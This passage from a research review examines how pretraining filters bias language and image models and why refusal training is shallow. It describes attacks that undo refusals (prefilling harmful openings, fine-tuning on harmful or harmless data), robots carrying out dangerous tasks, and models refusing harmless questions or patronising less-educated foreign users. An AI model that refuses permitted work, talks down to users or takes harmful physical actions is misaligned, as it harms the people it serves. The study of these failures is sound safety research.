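A higher removal rate does not prove that a filter made more mistakes. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed, but it was not among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample. The Shutterstock list consists mostly of sexual terms, so nearly all the flagged sentences about Central Americans presumably contained one. Some of these sentences may have been harmless, while others may have been sexualised portrayals that a developer would want to remove.

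Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and judge whether keeping or deleting each one would do more harm. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail. One of these, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, explained how doctors examine a wart. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures don't show the filters' error rates in normal use. Two readers are also too few to represent different views of harm, and these two disagreed on 15% of the sentences.

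The filters also missed harmful text. All four let through an advertisement for sexual webcam shows that one student wanted to remove because it objectified sex workers. A student wanted to keep a similar advertisement for escorts in Hyderabad because deleting it could leave sex workers unrepresented.

### Effects on trained models

None of these audits involved training a model on the filtered text. Dodge and colleagues predicted that models trained on C4 would do poorly with text by and about minorities, but did not test this.

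The most direct test comes from Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They scored C4 with the Perspective API, the toxicity classifier described earlier, and trained models with 1.4 billion weights from scratch. One model used the whole corpus, and the others used the 85%, 57% or 22% of documents that scored below three increasingly strict thresholds. The researchers then measured how much each filter raised the loss on text about or by different groups:

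- **Gender.** The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. The filtered models did worse on both, but especially on sentences about women.
- **Ethnicity.** Filtering raised the loss more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. The rise was largest for Hispanic Americans, although text about them had been the easiest to predict before filtering.
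- **Dialect.** The unfiltered model already had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English, compared with 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

The filter was the only planned difference between these models, so comparing them gives much better evidence of cause and effect than auditing a corpus. Part of the effect may come from the amount of text rather than the filter's choice of text. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. A shortage of text might affect rare dialects more than common ones, and the researchers did not train a model on a random 22% of the corpus for comparison.

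Loss can also hide a strong bias. Welbl and colleagues show this for a program that screens a finished model's output. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, and suppose that the program accepts every text with a probability of at least $\epsilon$. Accepting some texts and rejecting others gives a new distribution $p'(x)$, which is never less than $\epsilon\, p(x)$. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens gives

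$$-\frac{1}{n}\log p'(x) \;\le\; -\frac{1}{n}\log p(x) + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

If the program rejects 99% of all texts that mention a woman, then $\epsilon = 0.01$. Almost no output would mention a woman, yet for a text of 100 tokens the loss would rise by at most $4.61/100$, or about 0.05 per token. By comparison, the strictest training filter raised the loss by 0.17 even on the least toxic documents. A small difference in loss therefore does not rule out bias, although a large one is good evidence of it.

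When the researchers gave the models tweets to continue, human raters judged the strictly filtered model's continuations less toxic than the unfiltered model's, for tweets in both African American English and White-aligned English. The raters found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects, but the Perspective API still gave higher toxicity scores to continuations of African American English. The API also seemed to react to the word "gay", which appeared in 30% of the strictly filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5.

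*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces such errors to the labelled examples used to train toxicity classifiers. The people who label these examples are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples. A classifier learns to associate both the dialect and these words with toxicity, and a filter that uses the classifier makes the same errors.

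Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2, an older language model, less toxic. None filtered the pretraining data, though fine-tuning on comments that people had labelled as harmless comes close. Where they measured how well the model predicted harmless tweets, every method made it worse, and more so for tweets in African American English and tweets that mentioned minorities. The dialect comparison used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, so differences in subject cannot explain that result. In a separate test, people rated the models' continuations of tweets in African American English as worse, mainly because the models changed the subject.

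Current models still do worse on African American English, but filtering is unlikely to be the only reason. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-5.5 models reasoning problems in both dialects, and all four families did worse on the African American English versions. Yang looked for causes at several stages. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, use slightly more tokens per word for African American English, but the accuracy gap remained when Yang made models read the text one character at a time. The reward models used in post-training favoured one dialect or the other depending on the task. Yang did not compare models trained with and without a filter, so the share of the gap that comes from filtering is unknown.

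### DALL·E 2's image filters

Image models have the same problem, and OpenAI measured it before releasing DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. OpenAI set the filters to catch as many of these images as possible, even if that meant also removing acceptable ones, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters deleted about 5% of the pictures, and most of the deleted pictures did not break OpenAI's rules.

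To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on filtered data and another on unfiltered data. The filtered version produced less explicit material, as intended. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

The filters assessed only the pictures, but OpenAI estimated whom they had removed by counting words in the captions. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggests that the web may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers may wrongly flag harmless pictures of women. Either cause would also leave the model with too few pictures of women in ordinary settings, for example as executives.

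Quality filters can have the same problem as safety filters. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined a common quality filter for images, which keeps a picture if another model rates it as matching its caption. The filter excluded data about LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates, and favoured Western countries over others. Some of these groups were already scarce in the unfiltered data.

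### Correcting the balance by reweighting

OpenAI corrected the balance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Let $p(x)$ be the share of images of kind $x$ before filtering, and $k(x)$ the probability that the filter keeps such an image. If the filter keeps a share $K$ of all images, the share of kind $x$ afterwards is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,k(x)}{K}.$$

To restore the original shares, the developer multiplies the training loss on each image by a weight $w(x)$ chosen so that $w(x)\,q(x) = p(x)$. Solving for the weight gives

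$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \frac{K}{k(x)} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{k(x)}.$$

Each image's weight is thus inversely proportional to its chance of being kept. The constant $K$ is the same for every image, so it does not affect the balance between groups.

Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and that a filter removes 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. Women's share falls from 50% to 47%. The weights are $1/0.8 = 1.25$ for women and $1/0.9 \approx 1.11$ for men:

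| | Before | Kept | Share after filtering | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,000 | 800 | 47.1% | 1.25 | 1,000 |
| Men | 1,000 | 900 | 52.9% | 1.11 | 1,000 |

In a real dataset, nobody knows $k(x)$ for every kind of image, so OpenAI estimated the weights with another classifier. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets and trained the classifier to tell which one an image came from. With equal numbers, the classifier's probabilities give the weight directly:

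$$\frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = w(x).$$

For example, an image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. This method needs no labels for gender or any other group, so it can also correct imbalances that the developer has not thought of.

The reweighting works only if the classifier is fairly crude. A very powerful classifier could learn exactly which images the filter removes. It would then give every surviving image a $k(x)$ of 1, so they would all have the same weight and the reweighting would have no effect. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that recognised broad kinds of image but could not predict whether the filter would remove a particular one.

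After reweighting, "woman" and "man" were each within about 1% of their original frequency in the captions. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier. Reweighting aims only to restore the unfiltered model's behaviour, so it does not remove the bias in the original data. The unfiltered model also drew more men than women as chief executives.

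### When too little material remains

Reweighting can work when a filter removes a fifth of a group's images, but not when it removes nearly all of them. The table uses the example of a group that starts with 1,000 images. The last column shows the random error in a model's estimates from the remaining images, such as how often members of the group wear glasses, relative to the error with all 1,000. This error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ if the surviving images are a random sample.

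| Share removed | Images left | Weight of each | Relative random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 800 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 200 | 14 |
| 100% | 0 | undefined | undefined |

In the fourth row, the model trains on only five different pictures, each with as much influence as 200 copies, so it may memorise them. OpenAI found that the training images its earlier models reproduced exactly nearly always had many near-duplicates in the data, and a large weight has much the same effect as duplication. Counting captions would not reveal this problem, because the weighted total is still 1,000. In the last row, no images are left to reweight.

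The surviving material is usually not a random sample either. If a filter removes every photograph of women at a beach and keeps those of women in offices, giving the remaining photographs higher weights produces more women in offices. Deas and colleagues found that the word list used to filter C4 had changed which grammatical features appeared most often in its African American English. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less common afterwards. Higher weights would reinforce this change, and would also amplify the lists of search terms and the advertisements that imitate the dialect.

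At the removal rates that Dodge and colleagues measured, the weights for C4 would be moderate, about 1.7 for African American English and 1.07 for White-aligned English. But they would raise the share of African American English only from 0.07% of pages to about 0.11%, its share before the word list was applied. To raise it further, a developer would have to find more text in the dialect. Deas and colleagues note that most filters are more likely to keep transcripts of everyday conversation in the dialect than tweets or song lyrics, but few such transcripts are available online.

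A developer can also avoid some of the loss by changing the filter. For its next image model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for material such as graphic sexualisation. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating women. An early version mostly depicted people who were white, young and female, so less filtering did not by itself give a balanced result. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people to users' requests.

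For text, *Towards Safer Pretraining* proposes a classifier, HarmFormer, that separates pages about a harmful topic from pages written with harmful intent. It could in principle keep a medical page that a word-list filter would delete. It would protect text written in dialect only if the people labelling its training examples did not mistake dialect for abuse.

Training can also target the unequal errors directly. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines safety filters for image generators that treat requests in some English dialects more harshly than the same requests in standard English. One remedy is to train the filter on equal amounts of six language varieties, but the researchers consider it impractical because there is too little labelled text in some dialects. Another divides the examples into 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and toxicity label, and minimises the error on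 whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_{g}\, R_g(\theta),$$

where $R_g(\theta)$ is the average error on group $g$ for a filter with weights $\theta$. This method can use unbalanced data, but it needs some examples from every group. The researchers had to leave it out of the test in which all the training data was in standard English, because it had no errors on the other dialects to reduce.

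## Why refusal training is easily undone and does not carry over to new settings

Refusal training has to suppress whatever harmful behaviour the model learned from text that the filters missed. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it does this mostly by changing the first few words of a response. They compared the base models Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the chat versions that Meta and Google had trained to refuse. When given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its responses with "I am unable".

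### The first few tokens

The probability of a whole response $y$ to a request $x$ is a product with one factor for each token. For a response of $n$ tokens, the product can be split after the first $k$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{k} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}_{\text{opening: training changes this}} \;\times\; \underbrace{\prod_{t=k+1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}_{\text{rest: stays close to the base model}}$$

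Training can make a harmful response improbable by making just one of these factors very small. Suppose a base model starts to comply with 80% of harmful requests and, once it has started, goes on to give harmful details 90% of the time. It then gives a harmful response to 72% of requests. If training cuts the first number to 0.1% and leaves the second unchanged, the overall rate falls to 0.09%. The model looks very safe, but a response that begins with compliance still turns harmful 90% of the time.

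To see which factors training had changed, Qi and colleagues had the base and chat versions of each model process the same harmful answers. At each position they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

$$D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

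Here $v$ runs over every possible next token, and $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. The divergence is zero where the two versions make identical predictions. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

Two further tests support this account. When the researchers started the base models' responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. The base models had no refusal training, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining seldom go on to help. When the researchers started the Llama chat model's responses with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of its responses were harmful. With the first 40 tokens, 57.0% were.

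### Why training stops at the opening

Part of the reason is that people who write example refusals do not start with half a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. Reinforcement learning scores the model on responses it writes itself. Once nearly all of these open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. They use "autoregressive consistency" for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it has begun. A model gives every possible next token $v$ a score $z_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities, $p_v = e^{z_v} / \sum_u e^{z_u}$. When training tries to make the correct token $r$ more probable, the pressure on that token's score is

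$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_r)}{\partial z_r} = p_r - 1.$$

Suppose a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02 and a later word, once the refusal is under way, a probability of 0.95. The training pressure on each word is one minus its probability, so it is 0.98 on the first word and 0.05 on the later one. The base model can already finish a refusal, so training has little to correct after the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for ordinary fine-tuning and DPO, provided training does not move the weights too far in total.

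Their proof assumes that the probabilities of later words are close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, these probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens for both refusals and harmful answers. However, Lyu and colleagues count values of around 0.5 as high for ordinary prose, and a word with a probability of 0.5 still receives half the maximum training pressure. The theory therefore explains why later words receive weaker training, but not why they would receive almost none.

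### Training refusals deeper into the response

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tested supplies the examples that people do not write. They collected 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the Llama chat model to produce the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The loss is

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

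The second term trains the model to keep giving its original answers $y'$ to ordinary requests $x'$. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to zero half of the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100.

After this training, a five-token harmful opening led to a harmful response in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%, and a 40-token opening did so in 4.5%, down from 57.0%. The training was less effective against attacks that search for text to add to a request, whose success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Ordinary answers became slightly worse, with a judge preferring them to an older model's answers 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

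Lyu and colleagues object that a model can also start producing harmful text later, after it has begun a proper refusal. They gave the Llama chat model three kinds of further training. One used ordinary refusals and another used the recovery examples just described. In the third, a program placed harmful text at 32 random points in a refusal, picked the point where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text, and trained the model to return to refusing from there. The table shows the share of harmful responses after 50 tokens of harmful text.

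| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Recovery examples | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Interrupted refusals | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on more examples of ordinary refusals gave almost no protection. The other two methods each worked best in the situation used in their training, and they protected less as the harmful text at the start got longer. When that text was 100 tokens long, twice the length used in training, both methods failed in about 21% of cases.

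Changing the order of training may also help. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a version that trains in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed the words of unsafe responses about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of refusal training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. Preference training can therefore affect a response well beyond its opening, although standard DPO does so only weakly.

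### Whether the training method matters

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models with 8 to 9 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on example responses. The second added written reasoning before each response. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The researchers measured how often the models responded harmfully to 420 harmful requests, many of them disguised, and how often they wrongly refused 250 harmless requests that sound alarming.

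| Training | Harmful: Llama | Harmful: Gemma | Harmful: Qwen | False refusals: Llama | False refusals: Gemma | False refusals: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 72.1% | 33.3% | 6.0% | 0.4% | 17.2% |
| Example responses | 34.3% | 31.0% | 7.4% | 59.6% | 36.0% | 62.4% |
| Examples with reasoning | 6.7% | 7.9% | 4.3% | 42.8% | 0.8% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 34.4% | 31.6% | 32.0% |

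Fine-tuning on example responses did worst on both measures in all three models. The ORPO models gave the fewest harmful responses but still refused about a third of the harmless requests. ORPO's advantage may come partly from the data, because it needs paired responses and so used different training prompts. On 2,000 harder requests, the ORPO models gave harmful responses 3% to 22% of the time, compared with 35% to 48% for the other trained models.

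The methods also produced refusals in different ways inside the models. Nguyen and colleagues copied activations from one request's run into another's to see which parts of the network influenced refusal. In Llama trained on example responses, the largest effect came from a single attention head, which worked against refusal. With reasoning added, it came from one of the network's other blocks, which promoted refusal. With ORPO, the influence was spread over many blocks. None of the three methods met all of the researchers' goals, which were to spread refusal widely, let developers strengthen it without harming general ability, and let them correct it through small edits. The researchers did not measure how far into a response each method's effect reached, so their results do not show which method makes refusals deepest.

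In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) consider it too strong to describe safety training as a thin layer over an unchanged model, as some researchers have done in response to findings like these. Studies that locate refusal in a few parts of a network, or in the first few tokens, show that some refusal behaviour in the tested models can be separated from the rest. Other safe behaviour may work differently. For example, the experiments on pretraining with stories of well-behaved AI measured which of two actions a model chose, and a change in that choice need not depend on an opening such as "I cannot". A chat model's safety also depends partly on the base model's tendency to continue a refusal, which comes from pretraining.

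### Fine-tuning on harmless data

If refusals depend on a few tokens, a little further training could remove them. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, its share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. By contrast, the models that had never learned hazardous biology resisted retraining for thousands of steps.

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers. The rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. When 1,000 examples of safe responses were added to the GPT-3.5 training data, the rate still rose to 22.1%, four times the original. The fine-tuned models complied more often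 with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with other harmful requests.

The 2024 paper suggests that the cause is a difference in how answers begin. Chat models learn to open ordinary answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. Fine-tuning therefore has to correct the first tokens most, and this may also change the first tokens of refusals. Consistent with this, when the Llama chat model was fine-tuned to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful responses reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600.

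The second remedy in that paper protects these opening tokens during fine-tuning. It multiplies the usual training pressure on each token by a weight,

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{chat}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At the start the two models are identical and the weight is 1. It shrinks as fine-tuning makes a token more probable than it was, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. If the third token has become ten times as probable, its weight is about 0.02, so training has almost stopped pushing on it. The same change at the 30th token leaves a weight of 0.89.

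They also started each constrained run with a warm-up, gradually increasing the size of the training steps over the first ten. The table shows the Llama chat model's rate of harmful responses, which started at 1.5%.

| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
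| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

The constraint made a large difference against harmful examples, but on harmless data the warm-up alone was nearly as good. With conversation summaries, the constraint had no effect without the warm-up. Unlike the warm-up, the constraint also lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems by about four points. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could impose either measure, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model without them.

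### Recognising harm without refusing

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent measurement in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five harmless datasets for 200 steps, producing 138 versions. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

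How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. In the main set of runs, which trained only small matrices added to seven of the models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 cases and raised compliance by a median of 22 points. Two other datasets of general or programming instructions weakened them in 18 and 15 cases. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the result by up to 26 points. A developer therefore has to test each fine-tuned model, because a safe result on similar data is little guarantee that the next model will be safe.

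A model might comply because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because the distinction no longer leads to a refusal. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model's activations to separate the two kinds of request. They then applied the same probe to the fine-tuned versions. If the probe gives each request a score $s$, the separation is

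$$d' = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{s}_{\text{harmless}}}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ within each group}},$$

and dividing the fine-tuned model's $d'$ by the original model's shows how much of the separation is left.

At the last word of the request, all 138 models kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The separation shrank at the last token before the response, which marks where the model should begin. Models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% there, compared with 87% for the others. The requests a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side. Fine-tuning also has a more general effect at this token, since a probe for request length got worse there too, but the decline in the harm probe followed the loss of refusals much more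 closely.

This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes a model forget what is harmful, one of the two causes the 2023 paper proposed. The evidence is limited, partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which makes them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% before the response. A probe also shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change at the last token causes the compliance.

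*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that turns recognition of harm into refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that models that take spoken requests still detected harm after harmless fine-tuning but stopped refusing, complying with up to 87% of harmful requests. Recognition may even grow stronger during a harmful response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through responses, and found that the activations at the marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the later it was inserted. A developer could use such signals to stop a response that the model does not refuse.

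### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to detect harmful requests. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found that some of these models lose their internal tendency to refuse just before they answer. They trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model would refuse, then applied the probe to every token of the reasoning. In poorly protected models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell sharply over the last few tokens. Better protected models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

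Yin and colleagues traced the collapse to a small number of attention heads. Switching off 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the models refuse more often, so longer reasoning seems to contribute to the collapse.

However, the probe may detect harmful subjects rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusal came from harmful requests and its examples of normal responses came from harmless ones. If so, the high scores during reasoning would show only that the model had detected the harm. The result would then closely resemble what Cao and colleagues found in models that do not reason first, where the separation also shrinks just before the response.

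The collapse also suggested a repair that needs few training examples. The researchers measured how far the predicted chance of refusal fell on each of 40,000 safety examples, then trained the models on only the 700 with the largest falls. They tested two models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. MMLU-Pro is a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

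| Training | Harmful responses, direct requests: Llama, Qwen | Harmful responses, disguised requests: Llama, Qwen | MMLU-Pro: Llama, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| All 40,000 examples | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The small set achieved most of the improvement with less than half the loss in general ability. The small number of examples needed fits the view that these models already recognise harm and need only a stronger link from recognition to refusal. Such brief training might be just as easy to reverse, but Yin and colleagues did not test this.

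### Other languages and robot control

The experiments so far show little about languages that are rare in the training data. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned only on English datasets and did not test other languages. Their probe could help determine whether a model that answers a harmful request in a less-used language failed to recognise the harm or recognised it but did not refuse. The first problem would call for better understanding of the language, and the second for refusal training in it.

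There is much clearer evidence for robots. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, five harmful tasks for a two-armed robot. The tasks were to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a baby doll, to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster and a lithium power bank in water, and to mix ammonia with bleach. The models and tasks stayed the same, and only the way in which the models gave their answers changed. These are the refusal rates when the robot was simulated:

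| What the model had to do | Refused |
|---|---|
| Explain the task to a user in text | 73% |
| Describe its plan in text, having been told that it controls a robot | 84% |
| Write a program for the robot | 25% |
| Move the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Move the grippers, with the objects also named in the prompt | 18% |
| Set the angles of the robot's joints | 19% |

Tests on a physical robot gave similar results. Six models refused 18% of 612 trials in which they moved the grippers, and three models refused 41% of 252 trials in which they set joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the physical robot.

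Some failures occurred because the models misidentified objects. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll, and both it and GPT-5.6 Sol described it as a bag. In other cases, a model identified the objects but did not work out the consequences. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the ammonia and bleach in 21 of 22 trials and still tried to pour them together in 18. In 174 trials where a model put the can on the burner, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models raised these dangers in text.

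Mistaken perception cannot explain most of the gap, because naming the objects made no difference and the models that wrote programs had no images to misread. The mention of a robot cannot explain it either, because it made refusals in text more common. The remaining explanation is the change from describing an action to carrying it out. If refusal training mainly teaches a model to begin a chat response with words such as "I cannot", it may have little effect on output that begins with a line of code or a gripper position. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

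The doll task was an exception to this pattern. Both Claude models explained how to stab the doll whenever a user asked in text, but once models controlled the robot, they refused this task more than any other. Models refused 69 times before moving the real robot, and in 35 of those cases they refused because the doll might be a real infant. The rates for individual models and tasks are uncertain because each task had only one wording and each model had few trials, but all seven models refused less often when they controlled the robot.

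## The same question asked by different users

Refusals can also depend on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed short user biographies before 1,817 multiple-choice questions and measured how the answers changed. They used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in 2026, but the models they tested were current in 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B.

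### Biographies with more and less education

One biography describes a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston. In another, Alexei, from a small Russian village, writes in broken English that he had little schooling and enjoys fishing and old cars. The researchers told each model to choose one of the listed answers and counted it as a refusal if the model chose none. The table shows the percentage of questions refused.

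| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| US, more educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| US, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, more educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude's refusal rate changed little when users were only less educated or only foreign, but tripled when they were both. Some of the refused questions were about sensitive subjects such as weapons, drugs and reproductive anatomy. Claude told a less-educated Iranian user that explaining the radioactive process in nuclear power plants would be illegal, but answered the same question correctly for every other user. The researchers read the refusals and found patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's responses to less-educated users, and in under 1% of those to more educated users. Some responses imitated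 the user's broken English.

To separate education from other details, the researchers also wrote matched biographies with nearly identical wording and hobbies. These are the percentages of SciQ questions answered correctly, with refusals counted as failures:

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
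| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

Claude again did far worse for the less-educated Iranian user. Llama's accuracy fell by at least 11 points with every biography, including the educated American's, so the extra text itself may have caused the drop. On TruthfulQA, the same biographies raised Llama's accuracy.

The results also depended on how the researchers wrote the biographies. With another set, Claude's SciQ accuracy for less-educated Iranians was about 80%. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the table above, but with this set it lost two to three points for less-educated users from all three countries tested. The size of any one gap is uncertain, but Claude did worse for less-educated foreign users with both sets.

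Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest several causes. Many native English speakers see non-native speakers as less intelligent and competent, and models may have learned this prejudice from the training data. Preference training could also contribute, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistaken beliefs. This could teach a model to be less accurate with people who seem uneducated. Preference training may also teach a model to withhold an answer that might mislead the user. The researchers did not test these explanations, which would require comparing models before and after each stage of training.

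The paper also warns that its generated biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the results. Few people introduce themselves like Alexei before asking a science question. But many chatbots now store personal details from earlier conversations, so a model may have similar information without the user repeating it.

### Personas in newer models

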